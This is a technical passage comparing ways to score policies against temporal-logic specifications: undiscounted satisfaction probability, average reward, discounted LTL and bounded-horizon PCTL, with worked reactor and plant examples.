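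Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, discount only at visits to accepting (marked) states. Each visit earns a reward of 1, multiplied by γ for every earlier visit, and the steps between visits add no discount. A trace with infinitely many visits therefore earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), however far apart the visits are. In their example, action A leads to an accepting state that recurs every second step, while action B leads with probability α to one that recurs at every step and otherwise to a dead end. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6, ordinary discounting gives A about 50 and B 60, so B ranks higher despite its 40 per cent chance of failure. Eventual discounting gives A 100 and B 60. The policy it selects falls short of the best satisfaction probability by at most 2 log(1/γ) times the largest average number of visits that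 any policy makes on violating traces. If that number is finite, the shortfall approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, drop the discount and maximise the long-run average reward per step. They consider an agent that has a single, unending lifetime and is never reset to a starting state after a mistake. They argue that discount factors close to 1 make learning slow and unstable, and that how close the factor needs to be depends on the unknown environment.

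The average-reward method covers absolute-liveness specifications, which stay true when any finite prefix is added to the start of a satisfying trace. F p, GF p and FG p qualify, but G safe does not. Average reward suits these specifications because a finite prefix doesn't change it either. The method also requires a communicating MDP, in which every state can be reached from every other state under some policy.

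Combining such an MDP with an automaton can destroy this property, because a wrong guess may trap the automaton. Kazemi and colleagues therefore let the agent reset the automaton, though not the plant, at a penalty. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each marked move and 0 for other moves. Early steps do not affect an absolute-liveness specification, so finitely many resets do no harm. If the penalty is large enough, every policy that depends only on the current pair and maximises the average reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. A standard algorithm, differential Q-learning, converges to such a policy. The penalty still has to be tuned, because its required size depends on how rarely a policy can reset while still resetting infinitely often, which the agent does not know in advance.

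Kazemi and colleagues compared this average-reward method with two earlier methods based on discounting. They tried 200 random parameter settings per method and problem, each for 10 million steps, without resetting the environment. The average-reward method reached probability 1 under at least one setting on every problem, while on many problems neither earlier method succeeded under any setting. When the earlier methods could restart from a good state, they also learned optimal policies, and training times were comparable. On one small grid, the average-reward method took 1 second, while the earlier methods took 10 and 20 seconds. On a larger grid, it took 16 seconds, while they took about 3.

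These results support the undiscounted target only in environments where the agent can reach every state from every other. Kazemi and colleagues prove that in such an environment, called a communicating MDP, the best satisfaction probability for an absolute-liveness specification is either 0 or 1. The theorem does not cover a plant with an overheated state it can never leave, or a choice between a 0.91 and a 0.92 chance of success.

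### When every action carries a risk

If "Make a" and "Make b" each have a one-in-a-million chance of overheating the reactor, the four pairs no longer form an end component, because every delivery carries some risk of leaving them. The highest satisfaction probability drops from 0.95 to 0. An optimal policy still exists, but only because every policy is now optimal, including a quick start followed by constant rushing.

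The argument from an unknown horizon also fails here. A reactor with a yearly hazard of 0.01 per cent is more likely to be safe at every finite horizon than one with a hazard of 1 per cent, and the two tie only in the limit. A policy that is strictly ahead in the limit is also ahead at all sufficiently long horizons, but a tie in the limit does not show which policy is better at those horizons. Someone with a long, unknown horizon should prefer the safer reactor. They could do so without choosing a number, by ranking one policy above another whenever it is ahead at all sufficiently long horizons, but they would then no longer be ranking policies by satisfaction probability.

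A deadline of, say, 1,000 years also distinguishes the reactors, but the infinite horizon was supposed to make choosing such a number unnecessary. The owner has to guess at a deadline unless there is a good reason for a particular one, such as a licence that runs for 40 years.

Eventual discounting also ranks the reactors, but for a reason its designers did not intend. If each reactor delivers at every step until it overheats, and each step lasts a year, then with γ = 0.99 the reactors score 0.99 and 0.50, where certain success scores 1. Both have a satisfaction probability of 0, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from the discount.

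The case for leaving the probability undiscounted is stronger in verification. In a randomised protocol, the designer introduces chance through coin tosses, and the model usually leaves out the eventual decay of the hardware. Probability 1 is then attainable, and a design that falls short of it has a flaw worth finding. Repair can have a similar effect in a physical system. If a crew can always restart an overheated plant, GF delivered may hold with probability 1 despite a constant hazard. The reactors then tie at 1 instead of 0, so the undiscounted probability still gives the owner no reason to pay for the safer one.

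### Speed as a second criterion

Defenders of the undiscounted probability can reply that speed or duration should break ties between policies with equal satisfaction probabilities, which requires no discount factor. In the three-state plant, "idle for n steps, then always slow" has the same probability for every n, and this tie-break selects n = 0. It also ranks the reactor that lasts 10,000 years on average above the one that lasts 100.

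Kazemi and colleagues show how to learn such a two-level ranking, with a second average reward as the tie-breaker. Their smallest example has two states and the requirement GF a. The proposition a holds only in the first state, and staying in the second earns 1 per step. The best policy visits the first state at longer and longer intervals, which satisfies GF a and still earns an average of 1. This policy needs unbounded memory, but policies with finite memory can get arbitrarily close to that average. In seven test problems, the learned policies all satisfied the specification with probability 1 and earned close to the best possible average.

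The tie-break has no effect when the probabilities differ even slightly. "Always very slow" still beats "always slow" by 0.917 to 0.909, although it takes about a hundred times as long. Jackermeier and Abate discount every step to avoid such outcomes. Exact ties will be rare among probabilities estimated from data, so the tie-break will seldom apply.

A strict two-level ranking also violates the continuity condition of expected utility theory. Suppose one reactor is safe forever, another explodes in a century and a third explodes tomorrow. Continuity requires some gamble between the first and third outcomes to be exactly as good as the second. Under the two-level ranking, any gamble with a positive chance of permanent safety is better than a reactor that explodes in a century, and a gamble with no such chance is worse, so none is equally good. The ranking therefore can't be represented by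 the expected value of a utility function.

One could treat probabilities within 0.01 of each other as equal and choose between such policies on speed, but this can make preferences circular. If three policies have probabilities of 0.900, 0.908 and 0.916 and average waits of 9, 90 and 900 steps, the first is preferred to the second and the second to the third on speed, but the third is preferred to the first on probability. Setting a minimum probability and choosing the fastest policy that meets it avoids the circularity. However, an owner choosing between "always slow" and "always very slow" would then take "always slow" if the minimum were 0.90 and "always very slow" if it were 0.91, so raising the minimum by one percentage point would make the average wait a hundred times longer.

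## The case for discounted temporal logic

Discounted temporal logic fixes how much delay a given gain in probability is worth, which neither a tie-break on speed nor a minimum probability does. It gives each trace a value between 0 and 1 that depends on how soon things happen, so an engineer can rank policies by their expected value.

### Discounted systems theory

De Alfaro and colleagues hold that a bug in the far future is less troubling than one today, and they built a general theory of systems on that judgment. They defined discounted versions of the standard properties of infinite traces and gave algorithms that compute their values to any desired precision.

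Gimbert and Zielonka (2004), in *Discounting infinite games but how and why?*, worked out what this theory amounts to when one treats a run as a game. The player receives a reward r of 0 or 1 at each step, and the whole run pays

(1 − λ₀) r₀ + (1 − λ₁) λ₀ r₁ + (1 − λ₂) λ₀ λ₁ r₂ + …,

where each λ is the discount factor of the transition taken at that step. If all the factors are equal, the weights are 1 − λ, (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on, which add up to 1. A reactor that earns 1 at every step until it overheats at step n, and 0 from then on, receives 1 − λⁿ. That is the share of the total weight that falls before the accident.

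Gimbert and Zielonka point out that Lloyd Shapley used nearly the same payoff when he introduced stochastic games in 1953. Shapley's games have a fixed probability of stopping at each state instead of explicit discounting. The yes-or-no winning conditions used in verification arise as limits when the discount factors tend to 1.

A discounted logic soon followed in *Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2003). It builds on a branching-time logic, whose formulas describe a state by what happens on some or all of the paths that leave it. The discounted "eventually" multiplies the value of a state k steps ahead by λᵏ and takes the largest result along the path. In an MDP, "some path" and "all paths" become the highest and lowest expected values over all policies. One of the paper's reasons for discounting also answers the problem of constant hazards.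 A discounted "always" scores higher the longer a system works well, even if the system is bound to break in the end.

De Alfaro and colleagues found that discounting requires a choice between two meanings of a formula, a choice that isn't apparent in ordinary logic. Suppose a quantity q is 0.2 now and will jump at the next step to 1 or 0, with equal probability, and stay there. With λ = 0.8, an observer who records the best discounted value on each path gives "eventually q" a value of 0.8 on one path and 0.2 on the other, or 0.5 on average. Someone who must decide now whether to stop gives it the larger of 0.2 and 0.8 × 0.5, which is 0.4. The researchers compare the first reading to recording the highest water level in a vessel, and the second to choosing when to retire on a changing bonus. The two readings agree on MDPs when every basic fact is either true or false and the formula does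 not nest one path quantifier inside another.

### The values of formulas

Almagor and colleagues extended LTL with discounting by keeping all the ordinary operators and adding a discounted "until", written U_η, for each discounting function η the user chooses. A discounting function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each delay i = 0, 1, 2, …, is strictly decreasing, and tends to 0. Examples are η(i) = λⁱ and η(i) = 1/(i + 1).

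The current state is step 0, and vᵢ(φ) is the value of φ on the trace from step i onward. The value of a formula on the whole trace is as follows, where "sup" means the largest of the numbers, or the limit they approach if there is no largest.

| Formula | Value |
|---|---|
| true | 1 |
| p | 1 if p is true at step 0, otherwise 0 |
| ¬φ | 1 − v₀(φ) |
| φ ∨ ψ | max(v₀(φ), v₀(ψ)) |
| X φ | v₁(φ) |
| φ U ψ | sup over i ≥ 0 of the minimum of vᵢ(ψ) and all vⱼ(φ) with j < i |
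| φ U_η ψ | sup over i ≥ 0 of the minimum of η(i) vᵢ(ψ) and all η(j) vⱼ(φ) with j < i |

The rules for "not" and "or" also determine the value of "and". Since φ ∧ ψ is short for ¬(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ), its value is 1 − max(1 − v₀(φ), 1 − v₀(ψ)), which is the smaller of v₀(φ) and v₀(ψ). Without U_η, every value is 0 or 1, and the rules reduce to those of ordinary LTL.

The discounted "eventually", F_η p, is short for true U_η p. For each i, the rule takes the minimum of η(i) vᵢ(p) and the numbers η(j) for the earlier steps j. Because η decreases, every η(j) is larger than η(i), so the minimum is η(i) if p is true at step i and 0 if it is not. The largest of these comes from the first step n at which p is true. With η(i) = λⁱ, and writing F_λ for this operator,

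F_λ p = λⁿ,

and the value is 0 if p is never true. The discounted "always", G_λ p, is short for ¬F_λ ¬p. If n is now the first step at which p is false, then

G_λ p = 1 − λⁿ,

and the value is 1 if p never fails.

A later violation therefore always scores higher, but each extra step of delay adds less. Delaying a violation from step n to step n + 1 adds λⁿ(1 − λ) to the score. With λ = 0.99, that is about 0.009 at step 10 and 0.0000004 at step 1,000.

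These values reverse the rankings that seemed hardest to accept without discounting. Let one step be a year and λ = 0.99. The reactor with a 1 per cent chance of permanent safety still scores 0.01, but the one certain to overheat after a century now scores 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. The reactors with constant yearly hazards of 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent no longer tie, but score about 0.50 and 0.99. Eventual discounting gave the same scores, but here the difference follows from the meaning of the formula.

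Discounting changes eventualities in the same way. In the three-state plant, where a delivery rules out overheating, "always slow" scores about 0.83 on the discounted version of the owner's requirement and "always very slow" about 0.09. Idling for 100 steps before starting multiplies a policy's score by 0.99¹⁰⁰, so discounting penalizes a delayed start.

λⁿ is convex in n (it curves upwards), so spreading out the possible dates of a delivery raises the expected value of F_λ, while spreading out the possible dates of a violation lowers the expected value of G_λ. Almost nobody in the experiment by DeJarnette and colleagues consistently showed the risk seeking over time lotteries that F_λ implies. Under G_λ, the reactor with a yearly hazard of 1 per cent scores 0.50, although it lasts about a century on average, and the one that is certain to last a century scores 0.63.

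Discounting also answers part of the objection that equivalent formulas receive different values. F p and p ∨ X F p received different values when F was discounted and X was not. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) discounts X as well, so that X_λ φ is worth λ times the value of φ at the next step. F_λ p and p ∨ X_λ F_λ p then have the same value on every trace. However, discounting X breaks the ordinary LTL equivalence between ¬X p and X ¬p. If p is true at the next step, ¬X_λ p is worth 1 − λ and X_λ ¬p is worth 0.

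### Checking a system against a threshold

Almagor and colleagues' main result concerns systems without probabilities, modelled as finite graphs. A formula's value on such a system is its value on the worst path, or the limit of its values on ever-worse paths if no path is worst. Given a threshold v, their algorithm decides whether the system's value is at least v by searching for a path on which the formula's value is less than v.

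For the search, the algorithm builds an automaton whose states are assertions such as "F_λ p > 0.5" or "G_λ p < 0.2". A discounted formula can take infinitely many values, so a naive construction would need infinitely many states. The threshold prevents this by, in effect, turning the discounted formula into an ordinary one with a deadline. With λ = 0.9, the value of F_λ p exceeds 0.5 only if p is true at one of the steps 0 to 6, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ about 0.48, so the automaton can reject after seven steps without p.

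When discounted operators are nested, a threshold on the outer formula implies a threshold on the inner one, which is higher the later the inner formula is evaluated. For F_λ G_μ p to exceed 0.5 because of a stretch of p that begins at step 5, G_μ p must exceed 0.5/0.9⁵, or about 0.85, at that step. From step 7 on, the required value is above 1, which G_μ p cannot reach however long the stretch lasts.

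An assertion that a value exceeds 0 has no such cut-off, because λⁿ never reaches 0, so the algorithm replaces the discounted operators with ordinary ones. The replacement is exact on traces that end in a repeating cycle. These traces are enough for the search, because an automaton that accepts at least one trace also accepts one of this kind.

The number of steps the automaton must count depends on how fast η falls. With λ = 0.99, the discount drops below 0.01 at step 459. With η(i) = 1/log₂(i + 2), also a valid discounting function, it stays above 0.01 for about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. For exponential discounting, the number of states is at most exponential in the length of the formula and of the numbers in it. An algorithm can generate these states as needed and keep only a few in memory at a time, so it uses polynomial memory. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest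 problems solvable in polynomial memory. Ordinary LTL model checking is in the same class.

The automaton tracks several assertions at once, so converting it to an ordinary Büchi automaton could further increase its size by requiring a state for every set of assertions. Many of these sets contain redundant assertions. For example, any path that satisfies "F_λ p > 0.5" also satisfies "F_λ p > 0.3". Almagor and colleagues keep only the strongest assertion of each kind, so the size grows only polynomially.

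Yes-or-no answers about thresholds do not give a formula's exact value. In *Formally Reasoning About Quality*, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2016) describe finding the exact value as an unsolved problem, but show how to approximate the value as closely as one likes. For example, if each question halves the interval of possible values, ten questions narrow it to less than 0.001.

The same automata help to build controllers that must cope with every possible environment. If some controller keeps the value of every run above v, the algorithm can construct one that keeps it at v or higher. This guarantee concerns the worst run, and maximising the average over random runs is a separate problem.

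### Discounting dates and discounting waits

The owner of a plant that should keep delivering may think "sooner is better" because they care less about the distant future, or because they care equally about all periods but dislike long waits in any of them. Almagor and colleagues keep the undiscounted operators alongside the discounted ones, so an engineer can express the second attitude without the first.

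The formula GF_λ p penalizes a long wait for p equally whenever it begins. From a given step, F_λ p is worth λ to the power of the number of steps until the next p. The outer G ("always") is undiscounted, so the formula takes the lowest of these values over the whole trace. The trace therefore scores λ to the power of its longest wait, or 0 if the waits have no upper limit. At λ = 0.99, a longest wait of 100 steps gives a score of 0.37, whether it begins at step 10 or at step 3 billion.

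Discounting also supplies the bound on waiting time that Kupferman and colleagues found missing from "eventually". The plant that delivers at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on scores 0 on GF_λ delivered, because its waits grow without limit. No ordinary LTL formula is true on exactly the traces where GF_λ p is positive, and Almagor and colleagues note that no automaton on infinite traces can recognize that set either.

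Requests and responses work the same way. In G(request → F_λ response), discounting restarts at every request, and the slowest response determines the score. Almagor and colleagues also give an example in which one discount rewards promptness and the other rewards delay. A disk loses bits over time, and a repair procedure at first causes more errors but fixes more of them the longer it runs. Their formula, GF_η(init ∧ ¬F_μ terminate), scores highest when the procedure starts often and runs for a long time each time.

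Alur and colleagues discount every operator by a factor strictly below 1. In their logic, the shortfall at step i is 1 minus the value of F_λ p from that step. To evaluate G_κ F_λ p, they multiply each shortfall by κⁱ and subtract the largest result from 1. The next table compares the formulas with both factors set to 0.99.

| Trace | GF p | GF_λ p | G_λ F_λ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| p at every step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
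| p at every step except for one wait of 100 steps, from step 10 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| The same wait, from step 1,000 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.99997 |
| p at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, … | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| p at every step up to 1,000, then never again | 0 | 0 | 0.99996 |

In the last row, a plant that shuts down for good after a thousand steps gets a nearly perfect score for delivering forever, because the score gives little weight to what happens after step 1,000. An owner who only dislikes waiting has no reason to accept that result.

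Discounting also changes "eventually always". Alur and colleagues show that an unbroken block of p that begins at step n and lasts m steps gives F_κ G_λ p the value κⁿ(1 − λᵐ), and that the score is the highest value among the blocks. Take a pendulum that a controller should swing up and hold, again with both factors at 0.99. If it is up from step 10 and falls 200 steps later, the score is about 0.78. If it is up from step 100 and never falls, the score is about 0.37, although only the second trace satisfies FG up.

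GF_λ p has a serious weakness in systems governed by chance. Suppose a plant delivers with probability 0.9 at each step, independently of earlier steps. A given stretch of k steps has no delivery with probability 0.1ᵏ, which is positive for every k, so an infinite run is certain to contain such a stretch. Waits therefore have no upper bound, and the score is 0. A plant that delivers with probability 0.999 at each step also scores 0. The score collapses because the outer operator, G, is undiscounted, just as G safe collapses under a constant hazard. Discounting G by date removes the problem.

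An owner can compromise by discounting dates much less than waits. With discount factors of κ = 0.999999 for dates and λ = 0.99 for waits, the penalty for a long wait at step 1,000 is 99.9 per cent of what it would be today. But using two different discount factors in one formula makes optimal policies much harder to find.

### Why mixed factors can require infinite memory

Alur and colleagues study discounted LTL in MDPs and score a policy by the expected value of the formula. They discount mainly because it lets an agent learn near-optimal policies from limited data. They also prove that an optimal policy may need unlimited memory when the discount factors differ, which is never the case for ordinary LTL in a finite MDP.

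Their example has three states. The system starts in the first and leaves it at a random time that the agent can't influence. The agent chooses how long to stay in the second state, where p₁ holds. The system then moves to the third, where p₂ holds, and remains there forever. The formula is F_κ G_λ p₁ ∧ F_λ p₂, with κ smaller than λ. The first part rewards entering the second state early and staying there a long time, and the second part rewards reaching the third state soon.

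If the system spends k steps in the first state and m in the second, the trace has the value

min( κᵏ(1 − λᵐ), λᵏ⁺ᵐ ).

The first term rises with m and the second falls, so the best m lies within one step of where they are equal. Setting them equal and dividing by κᵏ gives

1 = (1 + (λ/κ)ᵏ) λᵐ.

Since λ/κ is greater than 1, the bracket grows with k, and m must grow with it. With κ = 0.9 and λ = 0.99, the best choices are these:

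| Steps spent in the first state | Best number of steps in the second | Value of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 127 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 475 | 0.005 |

For large k, each further step in the first state requires about 9.5 more steps in the second. The agent must therefore remember k exactly, and k can be any positive number. A policy with finite memory cannot distinguish all values of k. Because every value of k has a positive probability, each resulting mistake lowers the expected value.

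The mistakes can have very little effect on the value, though. A trace with k = 50 has a value of at most 0.005, and long stays in the first state are rare unless the chance of leaving it is small. Alur and colleagues prove that for any ε > 0, some policy with finite memory comes within ε of the best value. Two traces that agree for long enough have nearly the same value, so an agent can plan for a fixed number of steps T and ignore the rest. T is large enough if λᵀ ≤ ε, where λ is the largest discount factor in the formula. With λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent must plan 459 steps ahead. But it must also remember which facts were true at each of those steps, and the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with T.

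Alur and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can compute an exactly optimal policy for mixed discount factors when one exists. No published solution seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest recent results concern discounted sums of rewards, whereas discounted LTL takes maxima and minima over time. Boker and Hefetz (2025), in *Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors*, extend automata that compute such sums from one factor to several. *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026) treats MDPs in which the agent aims for a target value of the sum. If the maximising version has an optimal policy, that policy needs either a bounded amount of memory, for which the paper gives a formula, or infinite memory, as in one of the paper's examples. *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (2026) gives algorithms for maximising the expected utility of a discounted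 sum, including utilities that jump at certain values, but only for a single discount factor.

### One shared factor

If all the operators share one discount factor, the difficulty disappears. Alur and colleagues translate any such formula into a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads the trace and outputs a reward at each step. The discounted sum of these rewards equals the formula's value on every trace.

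For a basic fact p, the machine gives a reward of 1 − λ at every step if p is true in the first state, for a discounted total of (1 − λ)(1 + λ + λ² + …) = 1. Otherwise it gives no reward. To negate a formula, one replaces each reward c with (1 − λ) − c, which turns a total of v into 1 − v. For F_λ p, the machine gives no reward until p is true, then 1 − λ at every step. If the rewards begin after n steps, the total is λⁿ.

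"Or" is harder, because the machine must output rewards that add up to the larger of two totals before it can determine which is larger. It runs the machines for both parts side by side and records the gap between their totals so far. After n steps, the remaining rewards total at most λⁿ. Once the gap is at least that large, the lower total can't overtake the higher one, so only the machine with the higher total needs to continue. Dividing the gap by λⁿ keeps it on a fixed scale, and Alur and colleagues prove that only finitely many scaled gaps can arise. No single scale works with two different discount factors, as in the three-state example, where the ratio (λ/κ)ᵏ grows without limit.

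Combining the reward machine with the MDP gives an ordinary problem of maximising discounted reward. Standard methods such as linear programming solve it exactly, and the optimal policy needs only the reward machine's state as memory. This convenience requires discounting dates and waits at the same rate.

### Goals that conflict

Some of these optimal policies are strange. Alur and colleagues consider G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p, which asks that p always hold and that p eventually fail. The agent starts in a state where p holds and can move, whenever it likes, to a state where p is false forever. If it moves after k steps, the trace scores

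min(1 − λᵏ, λᵏ).

This is highest when λᵏ is about one half, so the best policy waits log(1/2)/log λ steps before switching, which is 69 steps for λ = 0.99 and 693 for λ = 0.999. The discount factor alone determines when the agent switches. The formula is a contradiction in ordinary LTL, so every policy satisfies it with probability 0, but under discounting it can score about 0.5.

A less artificial requirement can have the same effect. Suppose a plant can deliver only by a process that overheats the reactor at the same moment. No trace satisfies G ¬hot ∧ F delivered, so every policy has satisfaction probability 0, and the owner could infer from this that the requirement can't be met. The discounted version instead ranks the policies, giving 0 to one that never delivers and the top score to one that keeps the reactor cool for 69 steps and then delivers and overheats it.

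Defenders can say that this is to be expected from a graded score. When two goals conflict, a good policy partly meets both, and Alur and colleagues describe balancing competing goals in this way. The defence works for goals that come in degrees, such as a long service life and an early replacement, but it does not help an owner who wrote an inconsistent specification by mistake.

### What the values no longer mean

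With λ = 0.99, an expected value of 0.5 for F_λ delivered could come from a certain delivery at step 69 or from an even chance between immediate delivery and none at all, so an inspector who sees only this value cannot tell a slow plant from an unreliable one. A satisfaction probability of 0.5, by contrast, means that half the runs meet the requirement.

A formula and its negation can also both be partly satisfied. If the delivery comes at step 69, F_λ delivered and ¬F_λ delivered each score about 0.5. The formula G_λ p ∨ F_λ ¬p, the discounted version of a formula that is always true, can therefore score as little as 0.5. This means that weakening a requirement can lower its score. In ordinary logic, a basic fact q implies every formula that is always true, so q is the stronger requirement. But q scores 1 if it is true now, while G_λ p ∨ F_λ ¬p can score only 0.5.

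The rule for combining two teams' results still holds, because the smaller of two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 is at least x + y − 1. If a policy has an expected score of 0.99 on φ and 0.99 on ψ, its expected score on φ ∧ ψ is at least 0.98.

Taking the smaller value for "and" has its own drawback, because the higher-scoring part of a conjunction does not affect the score. For example, a plant that keeps running after its first delivery might have the specification F_λ delivered ∧ G_λ ¬hot. With λ = 0.99, a delivery at step 10 gives the first part a value of 0.904. Overheating at step 234 or later leaves the second part above 0.904, so it does not lower the score. An owner who ranked policies by this score would therefore have no reason to pay to prevent overheating at step 234, even if it caused an explosion.

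Averaging the two parts would make every explosion count. This is easy for a whole requirement when both parts share one discount factor, because one can average the rewards of the two reward machines. Averaging also removes the odd switching policy. The average of 1 − λᵏ and λᵏ is one half for every k, so all the policies for G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p tie, as they do without discounting.

Almagor and colleagues prove that adding an averaging operator that engineers can use anywhere inside a formula makes model checking undecidable for their logic, even with a single discounting function. The average of x and 1 − y is at least one half exactly when x is at least y, so averaging allows a formula to compare the lengths of two waits. With such comparisons, a formula can describe the run of a machine with two counters, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine halts. Model checking remains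 decidable with averaging in the discounted branching-time logic, which can express less about individual paths.

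## The case for a bounded horizon

A discounted score of 0.5 may describe a slow plant or an unreliable one. If the owner instead ranks policies by the probability of a delivery within 100 steps, a score of 0.5 can only mean a 50% chance of meeting that deadline. The deadline also excludes deliveries that take a billion steps, which count as successes under an undiscounted probability. However, the owner has to choose the deadline and accept whatever a policy does after it.

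### Bounded until

LTL can express a deadline only by counting steps with X. In 1994 Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which builds the time limit into the operator. Its bounded until, p U≤k q, means q is true at some step from 0 to k and p is true at every step before that. F≤k q is short for true U≤k q. G≤k p is short for ¬F≤k ¬p, which means p is true at every step from 0 to k.

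PCTL then sets a threshold on the probability of such an event. The formula P≥0.95(¬hot U≤100 delivered) is true in a state if a plant that starts there has at least a 95 per cent chance of delivering within 100 steps without overheating first. In an MDP, this must hold under every policy. To rank policies, an engineer drops the 0.95 threshold and maximises the probability itself.

To compute that probability, one works backward from the deadline. Let x_k(s) be the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching a state where p is true within k steps of state s. Then

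x_k(s) = 1 if p is true in s,

x_0(s) = 0 if p is false in s, and otherwise

x_k(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) x_{k−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. For a bounded until such as ¬hot U≤k delivered, one also sets the value of every hot state to 0.

Suppose there are no choices to make, p is false now, and each step makes it true with probability 0.1. The recursion becomes x_k = 0.1 + 0.9x_{k−1}, so x_k = 1 − 0.9ᵏ. The probability is 0.651 for k = 10, 0.990 for k = 44 (the first deadline at which it exceeds 0.99), and 1 without a deadline.

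### Equal weight up to the deadline

Under both F≤k p and G≤k safe, all steps up to k count equally and later steps don't count. Delaying an event from step k to step k+1 therefore matters more than a one-step delay ever does under discounting.

Sometimes an owner has exactly this preference. A vaccine shipment has to arrive before the doses expire, and a reactor with a 40-year licence has to stay safe for those 40 years and then until it has been dismantled. In these cases the deadline is already part of the task, while a discount factor would have to be made up.

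A bounded formula is still either true or false on each trace, so weakening a requirement never lowers its score, although it can in discounted LTL. The bounded probability also differs between the reactors with yearly hazards of 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent, which both score 0 on an infinite horizon.

A bounded horizon also limits the effect of errors in the model. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's probability for any set of next states is within ε of the true one. Replacing the model with the real system one step at a time changes the probability of a k-step event by at most ε per step, so the total error is at most kε. If the model includes no hazard and the true hazard is 0.0001 per step, the model overstates the chance of 100 safe steps by about 0.01. On an infinite horizon, the model's probability of G safe is 1, while the true probability is 0. Discounting limits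 the error in much the same way, and with λ = 0.99 it is again about 0.01.

Bounded horizons also help with controllers that are hard to analyse. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study neural networks that balance a pole on a cart or control a pendulum despite hardware faults, such as a command failing to execute or executing twice. There are infinitely many states because the positions and speeds are continuous. But each state has only finitely many successors, so from one starting point the system can reach only finitely many states in k steps. The recursion above, with "fail" in place of p, then gives the exact probability of failure.

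Engineers want a guarantee for a whole region of starting points, so Bacci and Parker group the states into boxes and build a finite MDP from them. If the network would choose different actions in different parts of a box, the MDP treats which part the state is in as a free choice. The highest failure probability over all such choices is an upper bound on the real failure probability. If a long enough run of faults can topple the pole from any position, the pole is certain to fall eventually, just as the patrolling robot was certain to crash. A guarantee for k steps can still be strong.

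### Gambles near the deadline

The best action under a bounded formula depends on how many steps are left. In the three-state plant, "fast" delivers with probability 0.5 and overheats with probability 0.1, while "slow" delivers with probability 0.1 and overheats with probability 0.01. The next table shows the recursion applied to ¬hot U≤k delivered, assuming the operator acts optimally after the current step.

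| Steps left | Success if fast now | Success if slow now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 0.780 | 0.723 |
| 4 | 0.812 | 0.794 |
| 5 | 0.825 | 0.823 |
| 6 | 0.830 | 0.834 |

With six or more steps left, the operator runs the plant slowly. In the last five steps, they switch to "fast" and accept ten times the risk of overheating per step, although nothing about the plant has changed. Running slowly is attractive because it usually leaves the plant intact for another try, but few tries are left near the deadline.

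The gamble gets worse if the operator also has an emergency action that delivers with probability 0.6 and overheats the reactor with probability 0.4. With two steps left, this action scores 0.6, against 0.74 for "fast". On the last step it scores 0.6 against 0.5, so the operator quadruples the risk of an explosion to make punctual delivery ten percentage points more likely. A late delivery and an explosion both score 0, so on the last step an explosion is no worse for the score than failing to deliver.

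With an exponential discount, where a delivery at step n is worth λⁿ, the best action for a running plant is the same at every date, because each step of waiting multiplies all the remaining values by the same factor.

Defenders can answer that gambling at a deadline is sensible when the deadline is real. An ice hockey team one goal down in the last minute is right to replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. The operator's gamble is a mistake only if an explosion is worse than a late delivery, or if a delivery at step 101 would have been almost as good as one at step 100. The first problem arises because the objective has only two levels of outcome, which is also true of the undiscounted probability. The second comes from the sharp deadline, and the owner can reduce it by averaging over many possible deadlines.

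### Violations after the deadline

Suppose servicing the reactor now carries a 0.001 chance of overheating it at step 1 and otherwise makes it safe forever. Without servicing, it runs safely through step 100 and then overheats at step 101 with certainty. The probability of satisfying G≤100 safe is 0.999 with servicing and 1 without it, so an owner who maximises this probability skips the servicing, and the reactor overheats at step 101. Servicing ranks higher under both the undiscounted probability of staying safe forever (0.999 to 0) and the discounted score with λ = 0.99 (0.999 to 0.64).

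A longer horizon only postpones this problem. With k = 1,000, the owner would service a reactor due to overheat at step 101 but neglect one due to overheat at step 1,001. Indifference to what happens after the deadline also becomes more harmful when the agent has something to gain before it. An operator who earns a bonus for output and answers for safety only until step 100 has a reason to pump waste into a tank that will burst at step 101.

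One reply is to use a rolling window, so that the deadline moves forward with the agent. At every step the agent chooses the best plan for the next k steps, carries out the first action and then plans again. With a window of 100 steps, an explosion at step 101 falls inside the window at step 1, and the owner can still order the service if it works at that point. A rolling window can also remove the gambles at the deadline. An operator of the three-state plant who always looks six steps ahead always has six steps left, so the operator keeps choosing "slow" and succeeds with probability 0.91 in the long run.

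That result depends heavily on the length of the window. An operator who always looks five steps ahead chooses "fast" every time and succeeds with probability 0.83. More generally, the window must be at least as long as the time it takes to prevent a violation. If a service works only when it starts at least 150 steps before the overheating, an operator with a 100-step window sees the danger 50 steps too late.

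A moving deadline can also bring back endless postponement. Suppose one action is certain to deliver immediately and idling is harmless. With a fixed deadline, an agent may idle until the last step, but then it has to deliver. With a rolling window of two or more steps, the plan "idle now and deliver at the next step" succeeds with probability 1 in every window, and an agent that keeps choosing this plan never delivers. Breaking ties in favour of earlier delivery solves this case, but not one in which waiting offers a slightly better chance each time.

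For safety, PCTL can turn the rolling window into a requirement, because it allows one probability bound inside another:

P≥1(G(¬hot → P≥0.99(G≤100 ¬hot))).

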